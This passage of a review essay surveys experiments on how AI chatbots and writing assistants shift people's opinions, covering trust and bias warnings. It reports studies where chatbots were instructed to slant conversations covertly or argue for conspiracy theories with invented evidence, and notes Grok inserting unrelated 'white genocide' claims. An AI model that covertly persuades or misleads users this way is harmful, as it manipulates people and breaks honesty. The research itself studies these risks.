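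People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Opinions in a later survey also shifted, by 0.22 standard deviations after the favourable suggestions and 0.19 after the critical ones. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

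Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's suggestions and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole. The assistant had a larger effect on what people wrote when they finished quickly, which suggests that convenience played a part, but the effect was still clear among people who took four to six minutes.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this influence arises. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions with a similar assistant. A suggestion typically appeared after the writer had paused for two seconds, often while they were still working out what to say. Writers then turned to judging the suggestion, and built on it if they agreed. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers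 accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

The writers felt fully in control because they could reject or edit anything. But they could only judge the ideas the assistant offered, and often did so before thinking of their own. Wise and colleagues similarly worry that people may mistake arguments a chatbot introduced for their own considered views.

This account gives a reason to expect knowledge to help, because someone who has read a lot about a subject has other ideas to return to after an interruption, while a novice may have nothing to put in place of the suggestion. Jakesch and colleagues recorded participants' education but not their knowledge of the subject, so their experiment can't test this. Social media would also be a poor topic for such a test, since nearly everybody has personal experience of it. Fisher and colleagues describe earlier findings on writing assistants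 as mixed, so the evidence is less settled than these results may suggest.

### Eight weeks of occasional persuasion

In all the experiments above, researchers gave participants a subject to read, write or ask about. But a company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for the subject to come up or have the chatbot raise it, which can be conspicuous. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

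Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more discreet approach. They built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and other common features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the service for four weeks before the experiment began, to get used to it. Most conversations ran on DeepSeek V3.2, but participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5.

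For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot that argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. When a conversation touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was supposed to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do so only once per conversation, and only if the remark fitted naturally. The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

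The hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, roughly ten times as much. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion's effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point of support and the open conversation's to about 21.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted version had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave all participants a daily economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of this group's conversations.

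The average effect of 0.034 SD includes this 40%. If we assume that they didn't move, we can work out the average effect on the others:

0.034 = 0.60 × effect on exposed people + 0.40 × 0

effect on exposed people = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues count people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side. Getting the slanted version raised the share exposed by 51 percentage points among people who completed the final survey, and the estimated effect on exposed people is 0.068 SD (95% interval 0 to 0.136). Either way, the hidden persuasion moved exposed people only about a fifth or a sixth as far as the open conversation did. The rarity of exposure therefore explains at most a factor of two in the tenfold difference.

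The most likely explanation is that the hidden messages were weak. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, the sentences naming it contained 54 words, compared with 212 in an open conversation. If AI persuades by supplying information, a couple of sentences should have a smaller effect than a long exchange full of facts.

Time may also have mattered, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but people may have seen a hidden message weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the survey, the effect per exposed person was about 0.14 SD. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal, because people who used the chatbot shortly before the survey may have differed in other ways.

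They also found no sign that having more persuasive conversations had more effect. Using conversations from before the experiment, they predicted how often the subject would come up for each person. The third with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views didn't shift more. This is weak evidence against a build-up over time, because if each conversation added the same amount, the gap between the two groups would be only about 0.03 SD, too small for the experiment to detect.

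### When people did discuss the subject

A side experiment on the same platform suggests that hidden slant is more effective when people discuss the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that favoured social media or one that gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss social media with it. The favourable version combined open argument with omission. It was told to argue that social media benefits mental health, avoid volunteering harms and look for favourable evidence when it searched the web.

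Opinions shifted by 0.168 SD, about three times the estimated effect per exposed person in the basic income experiment and half the effect of the open conversation. Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on much the same subject with a writing assistant. About 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, but after nine weeks the estimate was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

The chatbot mainly changed people's beliefs about harm. They became less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people's mental health or that scientists consider social media harmful. Their support for banning children under 16 from social media barely changed. The belief about scientists recovered slowly and was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the initial survey. Better informed people might be able to check these beliefs against what they already know, but the researchers didn't report the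 results by how much people knew.

### Which people did the hidden persuasion move?

The basic income experiment provides little evidence on whether less informed people moved further. Velez and colleagues compared their groups on twenty traits, including education and political interest, but did not test what participants knew about basic income. Even with such a test, they could not have made a useful comparison because the average effect was so small. If they had split the sample into equal halves by knowledge, the true effects in the two halves would have had to differ by about 0.10 SD, three times the average effect, to give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

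The results for attitude strength and trust are also imprecise. The hidden persuasion worked about equally well on people with moderate and extreme views of basic income (p = .80), but the effect could have disappeared or more than doubled one point further from the middle of the five-point scale. People who had trusted the platform beforehand moved 0.060 SD and the others 0.021 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .38).

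The open conversation gives a better test because its effect was much larger. It moved people with more extreme views somewhat less, with the shift shrinking by 0.078 SD for each point further from the middle of the scale (p = .046). This is some support for the idea that people with firm opinions are harder to sway, but the result was no longer significant when the researchers left out people who started with a neutral view.

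### Does noticing the slant protect people?

Fisher and colleagues concluded that recognising a chatbot's bias didn't reduce its influence. They asked participants at the end whether the chatbot had been biased, and 54% of those who had used a slanted version said that it likely or definitely had. They found no significant difference between how far these people's views moved and how far the views of those who hadn't noticed did.

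Their analysis can't really support that conclusion, because it estimates whether people who noticed the bias moved further in the conservative direction overall, without separating the liberal chatbot from the conservative one. Suppose noticing the bias halved how far everyone moved. People who noticed would then move less towards whichever side their chatbot favored. Because the two chatbots push in opposite directions, these reductions largely cancel out when both are about equally persuasive, as they were for Democrats on the conservative policies, and noticing appears to have no effect.

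On the liberal policies, only the conservative chatbot had a clear effect, so if noticing the slant protected people, that should have been visible there. If noticing had halved the effect, the coefficient would have been very roughly −0.4. It was −0.31 for Democrats and −0.02 for Republicans, with standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.4. These results are consistent with either no protection or a good deal of it.

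The finding on AI knowledge has the same weakness. Fisher and colleagues report that people who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected by the slant. The evidence is one coefficient, −0.79 for Democrats on the conservative policies (p = .01). The other three in the policy task weren't significant. Democrats who said they knew more about AI moved further in the liberal direction whichever chatbot they used, which would count as resistance to the conservative chatbot but extra susceptibility to the liberal one. Only 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans claimed to know more than most, and those Democrats were about six years younger on average than other Democrats, so age could explain the result. Fisher and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis for further research.

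People seem to notice a slant mainly when they disagree with it. In the writing experiment, 30% of people whose opinion differed from the assistant's denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of people who shared its opinion. Someone with no opinion on a subject may therefore be less likely to notice a slant, even if they are generally knowledgeable.

Velez and colleagues found that participants were slightly suspicious of even the restrained version of their chatbot. Compared with people who had the ordinary version, they rated it 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. The open conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD. Hiding the persuasion reduced both suspicion and the effect on opinions about tenfold.

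The open conversation also shows that people can realise a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still change their minds a good deal, though they might have moved further if they hadn't realised. To find out, researchers have to make randomly chosen participants suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* by warning some participants about bias before they talked to ChatGPT.

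## Do trust in AI and knowledge of AI change how far people move?

If a warning about bias works, it should do so by making people give less weight to the chatbot's answers. In the Bayesian formula, this weight is separate from how firmly people hold their own beliefs, so trust in AI could matter as much as knowledge of the subject. People who trust AI more seem to change their beliefs more, though the difference is modest and some experiments haven't found it. Warnings have a clearer effect, but they can also stop people from accepting correct answers.

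### Trust and belief in conspiracy theories

Much of the evidence on trust comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true on a scale from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory with some participants for three rounds, while others discussed something unrelated. In two experiments, the arguments reduced belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points relative to the control group. The effect in the first experiment had not faded two months later.

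The researchers tested up to eleven traits together, and only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently changed the effect. People with more of either moved further. Education, familiarity with AI and use of AI made no consistent difference. But even among people with minimal trust in AI, the median estimated effect was still 9.8 points.

Testing traits together can hide an effect of education, because it compares people with different levels of education but the same level of trust. If education made people harder to persuade by making them warier of AI, the difference would appear as an effect of trust.

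In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis applied the screening criteria in a way that didn't match the paper, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files in the paper's data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The screened samples are now 748 and 1,346 people, and the conversations still reduced belief by about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

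The best estimate for trust comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which combined the two original experiments with a new one, totaling 2,594 people. Before the conversation, everyone rated the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Each extra point of trust went with 2.1 points more persuasion (95% interval 1.3 to 3.0), so someone who agreed with the statement (6) would move about 8.5 points further than someone who disagreed (2). People one standard deviation below average in trust still moved 10.7 points. If a standard deviation is about 1.5 points on the trust scale, the average effect was about 14 points, and each standard deviation of trust changed it by about 3 points, or nearly a quarter.

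These figures don't show that trust in AI caused the difference. The chatbot always defended the accepted account of events, so people who trust institutions had a reason to believe it whatever they thought of AI. The question about trust in AI may partly measure a general willingness to accept official accounts. If so, trust in AI would matter less when a chatbot argues about tax rates or promotes a conspiracy theory.

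In the new experiment, people moved about as far whether or not they said they had already heard many arguments against their belief and discussed it with people who disagreed. The estimated difference was 0.7 points less movement per standard deviation of prior exposure (95% interval 3.5 less to 2.1 more). This doesn't fit well with the idea that facts persuade because they are new to people. But the chatbot tailored its case to each person's evidence, so its replies may still have been new to them.

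People moved 2.6 points less for each standard deviation of additional education, a result just short of significance (p = .056). If this estimate is right, people one standard deviation below average in education moved about 16 points and those one above moved about 10. This fits the common assumption, but the evidence is weak because education had no consistent effect in the 2024 experiments and was one of many traits tested.

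### Mixed results elsewhere

Results on trust are less consistent in political experiments. Lin and colleagues found that trust was the most useful trait for dividing their Canadian sample by how far people moved, but not their Polish sample. Neither Aldahoul and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues found that trust made a significant difference.

These null results don't contradict the finding on conspiracy theories. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, the steered models moved people by about 10 percentage points. If each standard deviation of trust changed that by a quarter, the difference would be about 2.5 points. Judging by the precision of the results for political interest, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 points or more. The estimate from Velez and colleagues was even less precise, because the hidden persuasion moved people so little.

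Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, studied 770 people over 3,080 conversations with leading LLMs on topics such as climate change and maths anxiety. People who trusted LLMs more reported changing their opinions more, as did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of thinking. The "only" in the title is too strong, because participants judged for themselves how much their opinions had changed, and people who trust AI may be more willing to credit it with changing their minds.

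*Just the Facts* reports that in the first of the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories, people who scored one standard deviation higher on open-minded thinking also moved 3.7 points further. This result and the one for people who enjoy thinking conflict with the common assumption that AI mainly persuades people who don't think carefully. But participants answered the questions about open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have rated themselves as more open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

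There is less evidence that people who know more about AI are harder to persuade. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that people with more AI literacy trusted the chatbot's competence less but didn't move significantly less (p = .22). Fisher and colleagues found one significant result for AI knowledge, but it could reflect age. Part of the problem may be that knowledge and use of AI have opposite relationships with trust, since frequent AI users in *Personalized to Persuade* trusted the chatbot more. A question about "familiarity" with AI captures both knowledge and use, so their effects could cancel out.

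### Telling people that the chatbot opposes their party

DiGiuseppe and Robison used bias warnings to test whether suspicion itself reduces persuasion. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), the published version of their paper, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1 with instructions to be truthful, tried for three rounds to persuade each person of the economists' view.

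Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- a mild notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral, but that companies work to reduce bias
- a warning that the model's training data made it lean against the participant's party
- a stronger version of that warning, with facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of him with a politician from the other party

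Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter party warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34% of those given no warning abandoned it entirely, compared with 22% of those given the stronger warning. The mild notice had no detectable effect.

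The percentages may slightly understate how much the party warnings reduced persuasion. The researchers chose topics on which people held a mistaken belief, and had no comparison group that discussed an unrelated topic. Part of the 1.20-point fall could therefore be drift in people's answers. If drift accounted for 0.20 points, the stronger warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34%.

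The stronger warning lowered general trust in AI by 0.10 standard deviations. Based on the conspiracy experiments, a drop that small would reduce persuasion by only 2% or 3%. The warning probably worked mainly by making people suspicious of this chatbot on this subject, a suspicion that a general question about trust in AI doesn't measure well.

Suspicious participants argued with the chatbot rather than ignoring it. DiGiuseppe and Robison had an LLM compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of becoming more dismissive. This fits theories of motivated reasoning.

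In the supplement to their preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether the warnings worked differently for people who said they knew more about the topic. They found no evidence of this, or that prior trust in AI made a difference. This result is about the warnings, not persuasion in general. Suppose that, without a warning, agreement fell by 1.5 points among people who knew little and 0.9 among people who knew a lot, and that the stronger warning reduced both figures by 0.34. The test would show no difference between the groups, even though the less informed people had moved much further. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't report how far each group moved.

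### Telling people how AI can mislead them

Orchinik and Rand gave people a more general warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some people in the second study also learned which side the model would take, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

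Across both studies, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), but that figure depends on how the results are averaged. Measured in points, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. The two methods weight the studies and topics differently, and the shift without a warning varied widely across studies and topics, so "a quarter to a half" is a safer summary.

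General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them wary of AI in general. The experiment on party bias gives some reason for caution, because general trust barely fell there too, yet people became less willing to accept a truthful correction.

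*Just the Facts* includes a similar test with conspiracy theories. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect by an estimated 1.8 points out of 10.9, but the estimate is imprecise. The table compares the warnings. The figures in its first and last rows are converted from published differences in points.

| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Reduction in persuasion | 95% interval |
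|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No AI is perfectly neutral | 2% | −12% to 17% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | This AI leans against your party | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, with details about Altman | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Someone can prompt an AI to manipulate you | 46% | 33% to 58% |
| Costello and colleagues | This AI will try to change your mind | 16% | −23% to 56% |

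The figure for Orchinik and Rand leaves out the people who also learned which side the model would take.

The mild notice and the general warning both described AI without mentioning a party, but only the general warning clearly reduced persuasion. The mild notice was partly reassuring because it said companies design these systems to give balanced answers, whereas the general warning said a model may have motives other than accuracy. The topics and models also differed, so we can't be sure the wording explains the difference in persuasion.

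These experiments are better evidence that AI knowledge matters than any comparison of people by self-reported knowledge. The relevant knowledge may be quite narrow. A programmer can understand in detail how an LLM produces text and still not consider, when asking about zoning, that someone may have instructed it to take a side. The warnings raised that possibility moments before the conversation. They may also have led some people to guess that the researchers expected them to resist. Neither team tested whether a warning still works a week later.

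### Believing that one is talking to an AI

Another way to study trust is to change only what people believe about who they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to another participant, but an LLM wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial position. People who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their opinions more.

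Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was effectively fixed. The experiment on party bias found the reverse pattern, as the stronger warning made people argue more and move less. The two results suggest that arguing back helps people keep their opinions. But researchers didn't randomise how much people argued, so arguing could be a sign of resistance rather than a cause of it.

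The label given to a chatbot had different effects across experiments on factual beliefs. In Goel's experiment on false or unsupported political beliefs (*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, 2025), everyone talked to ChatGPT, but some people thought they were talking to a human expert or a layperson. Believing the partner was an expert increased the change in beliefs, while believing it was ChatGPT did not. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also reduced these beliefs when people thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots reduced such beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

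These findings would be compatible if an AI label makes people less inclined to argue, and so easier to persuade, but also gives the answers less authority than an expert would have. The first effect may dominate on a question like the best time to exercise, where authority hardly matters. Authority matters a good deal when the question is whether a vaccine is safe, so the two effects could roughly cancel out there. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has used the same labels on both kinds of topic.

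### Do people who know less trust AI more?

If people who know little about a subject also tend to trust AI, they could change their beliefs more because of that trust rather than their lack of knowledge. There isn't much evidence that the two go together, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had Americans use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. People who paid more attention to climate change found the claims and ChatGPT's responses more credible overall, as did people who were more familiar with ChatGPT.

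Wang's result is only a rough guide, since attention isn't the same as knowledge. People who accepted the scientific consensus also gave higher credibility ratings. They may have believed ChatGPT because it agreed with them. If so, they would trust it less on subjects where it disagreed.

If people who know less tend to trust AI more, trust could make knowledge appear to have a small effect even if it had none. Suppose that knowledge and trust have a correlation of −0.3, and that each standard deviation of trust adds about 3 points to a 14-point effect. People one standard deviation below average in knowledge would then move about 15 points, and those one standard deviation above would move about 13. Trust couldn't account for a twofold difference between these groups, which would be a gap of about 9 points, because even a perfect negative correlation would produce a gap of only about 6.

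If better informed people trust AI more, as Wang's results suggest they might, that trust would hide some of the protection their knowledge gives them. By the same calculation, a correlation of +0.3 between knowledge and trust would hide about 2 points of a real difference. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of knowledge should therefore also measure trust before the conversation.

The timing of the trust measurement matters because a conversation can itself change trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. Afterwards, those who had heard the case for the theory reported greater trust in AI than those who had heard the case against it. If researchers had measured trust only at the end,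 they might have mistaken this effect of being misled for evidence that trusting people are easier to mislead.

People also find it hard to tell from the conversation alone whether an AI deserves trust. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from LLMs that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. They relied more on the LLMs that had been right, but only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

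This suggests a different connection between knowledge and trust. Someone who knows a subject well can recognise wrong answers without anyone pointing them out, and so can learn to distrust a poor source. A novice may start with the same trust but have no reason to lower it. If so, low knowledge and high trust would overlap little in a single conversation, but could overlap more after months of use. Most of the experiments that measured trust and persuasion lasted one session, so they can't test this.

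### The cost of distrust

General distrust protects people against a slanted chatbot, but it also makes them less likely to learn from an honest one. Orchinik and Rand leave to future work whether their warning also weakens accurate persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot gave truthful arguments for a view that most economists share, so the persuasion that the warnings prevented would have corrected people's beliefs.

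Whether distrust helps people therefore depends on how often chatbots mislead them. Suppose someone has ten conversations that each move a belief by 10 points, nine towards the truth and one away from it. A general warning that reduces every shift by 28% prevents 2.8 points of movement away from the truth, but also 25.2 points of movement towards it. If all the shifts are equally large, such a warning helps only when more than half of the conversations mislead people.

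The balance is different for contested political questions, which may have no correct answer. On these questions, a warning mainly protects people from pressure to take one side, though it could still lead them to reject accurate facts about the policy. If the warning appears only when a company or regulator has found a slant in a particular model, people can keep learning from other models, but they would get no warning about a slant that nobody has found yet.

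Distrusting AI also gives people only limited protection against being persuaded by it. People with low trust in AI still moved about 10 points in the conspiracy experiments, and nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained even with the stronger party warning. That warning did make people 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. If they do use it less for this, they will see fewer slanted answers but also fewer corrections.

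A warning also doesn't have to be true to reduce persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and they found no significant difference between the parties in how much the warnings reduced persuasion. Politicians could use the same method to make their supporters distrust an accurate chatbot. Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

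## Do people who know less gain more from right answers and lose more from wrong ones?

When a question has a right answer, researchers can test what people knew beforehand and tell whether a shift in belief helped or harmed them.

People who know less should gain more from right answers, because they have more mistakes to correct. It is less obvious that they lose more from wrong ones, since a chatbot can't mislead someone into a mistake they have already made. Experiments show that AI can shift people's beliefs substantially toward right or wrong answers, but they rarely compare people by how much they knew beforehand.

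### The weight people give to advice

Psychologists who study advice ask people for an estimate, show them somebody else's and let them revise their own. They then calculate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight given to advice is 0 for someone who ignores it and 1 for someone who adopts it. Suppose wind provides 30% of a country's electricity, and a chatbot gives that figure. A novice who first guessed 10% revises to 20%, moving 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.5. An engineer who first guessed 26% revises to 27%, moving 1 of 4 points, a weight of 0.25. The novice moved ten times as many points as the engineer because the novice gave the advice twice the weight and started five times as far from it.

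In the Bayesian formula, this weight is t₁ / (t₀ + t₁), so trust in the adviser raises it and a firm prior belief lowers it. In practice, the measure is least reliable for people who know a lot. If the engineer had started at 29% and revised to 31%, the weight would have been 2, even though both estimates were nearly right. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) follow the usual practice of counting weights above 1 as 1 and weights below 0 as 0.

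In one of their experiments, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. On average, people moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. Earlier studies of advice from people found average shifts of 30% to 35%. When the adviser is a single randomly chosen person, the best policy is generally to move halfway, so most people pay too little attention to advice.

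Experts may rely even less on advice. Logg and colleagues also compared 301 lay people with 70 national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made their answers less accurate. One task was again to guess a weight from a photograph. A career in security doesn't help with that, so the professionals may have been overconfident in general rather than relying on relevant knowledge. The advice was also only a number, without the arguments an LLM would supply.

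The same average weight on advice can result from very different reactions. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) proposes that people first decide whether to respond to advice and then decide how far to move. Only 34% to 54.5% of answers changed after advice from an AI, depending on the task. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves two fifths of the way, or that two fifths of people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it. In the second case, wrong advice would leave two fifths of people with the wrong answer and the rest unaffected.

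An AI can also shift people's beliefs without giving an argument. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked people to judge whether statements about health were true. More than half moved towards the AI's verdict even when they were told only that the AI thought the statement was true or false. Receiving a verdict at all often mattered more than the kind of advice that came with it.

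### Why informed people have more to lose

A question with two possible answers shows why gains and losses needn't go together. Let p be the chance that a person answers correctly alone, and let s be the chance that they switch when a chatbot argues for the other answer. Then:

gain from a right answer = s × (1 − p)

loss from a wrong answer = s × p

Suppose a novice is guessing, so p is 0.5, and switches 40% of the time. Right answers from the chatbot raise the novice's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and wrong ones lower it by 20. An expert with a p of 0.9 who switches 20% of the time gains 2 points from right answers and loses 18 from wrong ones. The expert switches half as often but loses nearly as much, because more of the expert's initial answers were right. To lose only half as much as the novice, the expert would have to switch no more than about 11% of the time.

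Which people a misleading chatbot appears to harm most can therefore depend on whether a study measures accuracy or how much beliefs change. Testing the common assumption requires measuring both, as well as what people knew before the chatbot answered.

### Persuasion in a paid quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly. In their first study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions about trivia, illusions and future events, and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted during each question with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or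 an AI and might or might not be helpful.

A second study tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the questions about future events with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. The last two columns of the table show the changes in accuracy divided by the number of wrong or right answers that could change.

| Persuader | Accuracy of people working alone | Change when arguing for the right answer | Change when arguing for the wrong answer | Share of errors corrected | Share of right answers lost |
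|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | +12.2 points | −15.1 points | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | +7.8 points | −7.8 points | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | +8.3 points | −17.5 points | 34% | 23% |

Measured in points, both models did more harm than good, but Liu and colleagues point out that people working alone already scored high, which left more room for losses than for gains. The last two columns account for this and show the opposite. Claude corrected about two in five of the errors people would otherwise have made and spoiled only about one in five of their right answers.

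This could mean that people who don't know an answer are easier to persuade. Wrong answers to a two-option question are often guesses, while some right answers come from people who know the answer. But it could also mean that arguments for true answers are better. The published results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The table may also understate how much the persuaders helped. When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time, so their accuracy on those questions should be 88.6% rather than 82.4%. The figures may differ because one counts unanswered questions as wrong and the other leaves them out.

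Liu and colleagues leave the effect of people's existing knowledge to future research. Their design would make it hard to study, because everyone with a persuader faced persuasion on all ten questions, so there is no record of how they would have answered alone. A short quiz beforehand on similar questions would have solved the problem.

The results do support the idea that people who know a subject learn to distrust a poor source. Claude started about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the humans but lost about 1 point of that lead with each question. The decline came from the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

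People who catch a chatbot in an error probably know more to begin with, which could explain part of this gap. But if knowledgeable or stubborn people followed everyone less, a similar gap should have appeared with human persuaders, and there was almost no difference there (59.1% against 60.0%). Knowing the answer to one question therefore seems to have made people warier of the chatbot on others.

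Novices may also rely more on how confident the chatbot sounds. Liu and colleagues found that words like "absolutely" and "definitely" explained a small part of Claude's advantage over the humans. Claude also wrote more, at about 70 words per question compared with about 14 for the humans, but message length didn't clearly explain its advantage once the researchers accounted for other features of the text. They didn't randomise the chatbot's tone, and their results don't show whether confident wording worked better on novices.

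Not every model beat the humans, since DeepSeek was better only at misleading people. Across the studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, LLMs and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations.

### Conspiracy theories people were unsure about

People usually care little about their quiz answers. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, an LLM argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Each of the 3,996 participants chose the theory they would discuss, and only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the LLM was nearly always on the accurate side when it argued against them.

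The first study used a version of GPT-4o with almost none of its usual safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, a difference in size that could easily be chance. The standard version moved people about as far, 12.9 points down and 11.9 up. On average, people who weren't sure gained about as much from accurate arguments as they lost from misleading ones.

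The first study's averages don't show that accurate arguments moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while misleading ones moved only 7% that far. The misleading arguments mostly persuaded people that the conspiracy theory might be partly true, whereas the accurate ones led a smaller group to abandon it.

The researchers also tested four newer models, which they explicitly allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all shifted people's beliefs by 16 to 25 points in both directions. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points even when it was told to raise it. Whether an unsure person gained or lost therefore depended partly on the developer's choices.

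#### Correction and the instruction to be truthful

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and talked to another LLM that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the correction came within minutes, and the correcting model was given the whole earlier conversation, including the instruction to mislead. Someone misled by a chatbot outside an experiment is unlikely to get a similar correction.

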